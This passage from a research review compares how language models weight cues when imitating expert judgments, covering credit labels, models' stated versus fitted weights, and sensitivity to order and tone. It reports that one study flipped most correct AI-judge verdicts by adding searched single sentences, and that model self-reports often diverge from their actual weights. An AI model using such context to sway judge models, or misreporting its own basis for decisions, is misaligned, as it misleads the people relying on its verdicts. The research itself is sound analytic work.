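*JudgeProfile* (2026) compared the two options using language models that judged which of two answers was better. In one version, the prompt stated six criteria. In the other, the model scored the answers on separate attributes and a regression combined the scores. For one small model, stating the criteria raised accuracy from 63.8 to 66.8 per cent but lowered similarity to the target weights from 0.59 to 0.54. A regression on the same six attributes reached 68.6 per cent accuracy and 0.57 similarity, and one on 12 attributes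 reached 69.2 per cent and 0.67. The target weights came from a regression on all 87 attributes, which gives the regression method an advantage on similarity but not on accuracy.

### What the German credit labels record

Weller and Barkett repeated the test on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records, each with 20 cues about a person and a label of "good" or "bad". They evaluated five models on 600 of the records, half of them labeled "good". The last column of the table gives the AUC of a regression that predicts the model's answers from the cues. The AUC is the chance that the regression scores a randomly chosen case the model labeled "good" above a randomly chosen case it labeled "bad", so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

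| Model | Similarity, no guidance | Similarity, weights stated | Agreement with labels | Rated good | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 9.2% | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 52.5% | 5.5% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 0.21 | 48.3% | 68.0% | 0.93 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 0.08 | 48.8% | 37.5% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | −0.06 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 0.94 |

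The cues predicted the models' answers better than they predicted the labels, for which the AUC was only 0.78. Yet the models agreed with the labels about as often as random guessing would, while a regression on the cues agreed with 71.5 per cent of them.

The labels record whether each borrower complied with the credit contract, according to *South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected version of the data. Weller and Barkett treat the labels as the bank's past decisions, and so read the low similarity as a failure to follow the bank's policy. Their records come from the repository's earlier version, *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), which describes people only as "good or bad credit risks" and so leaves the labels' meaning unclear. Everyone in the data had received credit between 1973 and 1975, so the records can't show how the bank decided whom to refuse.

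In lens model terms, the labels are the criterion, not a judgment. The AUC of 0.78 measures how predictable repayment was, and the models' higher figures measure how consistently they applied their own policies. A cosine near zero means the models weighted the cues very differently from a regression that predicts repayment. So the experiment shows that a model can be highly consistent and still judge badly. A model could also be consistent without being faithful to an expert, but testing that requires the expert's decisions, as in the human rights cases.

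The corrected version also suggests why the models did so badly. The 1994 version, which Weller and Barkett cite as their source, contains severe errors in its explanations of the codes. These errors can mislead a language model that reads the explanations, but they don't affect a regression, which uses only the codes. The 70 per cent share of good borrowers isn't the bank's approval rate, because whoever assembled the sample deliberately included many extra bad credits. When the researchers told Grok 4.1 Fast that it approved too few people compared with this 70 per cent, it rated 99.5 per cent of applicants as good.

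The findings on protected attributes need the same correction. In the regression on the labels, the relative weight was 0.16 for sex and marital status and 0.13 for foreign-worker status. The models' average weights were lower, at 0.08 and 0.11. When the prompt stated the weights, the models relied more on ordinary financial cues. The average weight of the checking account, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.35. But the weight of foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and stayed the same in the fifth, and the average weight of sex and marital status barely changed.

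Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may have resisted using protected attributes, perhaps because of their safety training, or may simply be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy. The models did shift away from foreign-worker status, whatever the labels mean, but this isn't evidence that they rejected a discriminatory lending policy. If loan officers had held foreign workers to a stricter standard, the foreign workers who got loans might have repaid more reliably than other borrowers, and a regression on repayment would then count foreign status in their favour. The evidence about sex is even weaker, because the data use the same code for single men as for women who are or have been married.

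### Weights a model states and weights it uses

One way to learn how much weight a model gives each attribute of an option is to ask it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate the answers are by training two versions of GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 fictional people, such as Macbeth, who was looking for a flat. Each person had random weights on five attributes, and the models saw 50 of that person's choices but never the weights. Regressions fitted to the models' new choices gave weights that correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the true ones.

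A regression on the same 50 choices would probably have done better, because the choices contained no errors. But the experiment also tested whether the models' descriptions matched their behaviour. When asked in a separate conversation how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave weights that correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50. After training on correct reports for half of the fictional people, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Common sense about flats doesn't explain the result, because the original models' reports had almost no correlation with the fitted weights.

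*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that people also have partial knowledge of their own weights. Models can choose accurately well before they can report their weights accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a larger open model on the same kind of task and measured the accuracy of its choices and reports at different stages.

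| Training steps | Correlation of fitted with true weights | Correlation of stated with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers never trained the model to report its weights. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well, but their reports didn't become accurate. In a 14-billion-parameter model, reports improved when the researchers trained only the early layers, the parts that process the text first. They suspect that a model can describe its preferences only if it stores them early enough to be picked up by the mechanisms it already uses to put things into words.

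A researcher who sees only the choices can't tell which stage a model has reached, so fitted weights are safer than stated ones. In the credit data, Weller and Barkett found that Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases, although the fitted weight for that status was small.

### Consistency across irrelevant changes

Researchers can measure random error in an expert's judgments by giving the expert the same case twice. Repeating a prompt is less informative with a language model, because a model set to give its most likely answer will usually repeat it. A better test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the tone of the text.

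*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested such changes on older and newer models that judge which of two answers is better. The table shows how far each change shifted their verdicts, in percentage points.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 38 | 29 |
| Appeal to authority | 13 | 12 | 32 | 14 |
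| Neutral note added | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Newer models are much less sensitive to order, but not much less sensitive to tone. A model that imitates an expert from written files could therefore give two equally strong applicants different scores because one file has a warmer tone. A regression on coded cues would have this problem only if tone affected the coding.

*JevOut* (2026) searched for the most damaging natural-sounding context that could be added without changing the correct answer, trying up to 64 additions for each decision. This flipped 61 to 73 per cent of the decisions that the systems had initially got right, and many of the successful additions were a single sentence. Ordinary files would flip far fewer, since they don't come from such a search, but an applicant who wanted a particular decision could run one.

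### Averaging people and removing one person's noise

A model trained on past decisions can outperform the people who made them, even when it models a single expert, because always giving the most likely answer removes random slips. It doesn't remove mistakes in the expert's rule.

The other reason applies only to groups. Suppose three judges make no random errors, but the first always gets drug cases wrong, the second fraud cases and the third assault cases. If these three kinds of case are equally common, each judge is right two thirds of the time, and removing noise can't help because there is none. But the majority is right in every case, so a model trained on all their decisions together can learn the majority's answers, even though none of the judges follows that policy.

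Zhang and colleagues proved versions of both results in 2024, but their chess experiment couldn't separate them because it pooled games from many players. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both outplayed their sources. Most of the gain came from a few positions where a typical player might blunder. Choosing the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 gained nothing, probably because those players' moves were more alike, which left fewer differences for a majority to cancel.

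Abreu and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to experts who know different subjects. A model can learn the right answer even when most people share a misconception, if the people who know a subject contribute more of the data about it. In their simulations, models became more accurate than any single expert when there were enough experts and each wrote mainly about what they knew. This would favour training on court systems where specialist judges hear most of the cases in their field.

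Another approach is to estimate each person's expertise and weight their decisions accordingly. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) did this for simulated demonstrators. When true expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all the demonstrators were poor (0.05 to 0.15), the errors grew to about 0.1 on most tasks, as large as the expertise itself. The method also misclassified many bad actions as good, though a later stage of training corrected most of these errors.

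A composite of many people, like the predicted judge in the New York bail study, is the wrong choice for capturing a particular expert's tradeoffs, though it may be the right one for predicting outcomes. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) trained language models on 3,960 decisions from a group of 132 people. Afterwards, the models predicted the group's decisions much better but missed its subtler preferences. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that models trained on many people's ratings of texts predicted a new person's ratings only slightly better when given that person's demographic details. To do much better, the models needed some of the person's own ratings.

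In chess, earlier models needed about 5,000 of a player's games before they predicted that player's moves better than a general model did. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 20 games, or around 800 decisions at about 40 moves per game. They first trained on players with long records, then started each new player from the most similar of those players. Prediction accuracy rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent.

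The gain was even smaller for Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), who adapted a general model to each of 16 twentieth-century champions in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* and raised average accuracy only from 45.0 to 45.5 per cent. They argue that counting matched moves can underrate a good imitation, because a player may choose differently in the same position on another day. So they also compared the overall pattern of moves, using a measure that is 0 for identical patterns. Adding a search through possible continuations cut accuracy to 26.3 per cent but improved the average pattern score from 0.141 to 0.101. The average imitation then differed from its champion as much as the two most similar champions differed from each other. Two sets of games by the same champion differed by 0.046 on average.
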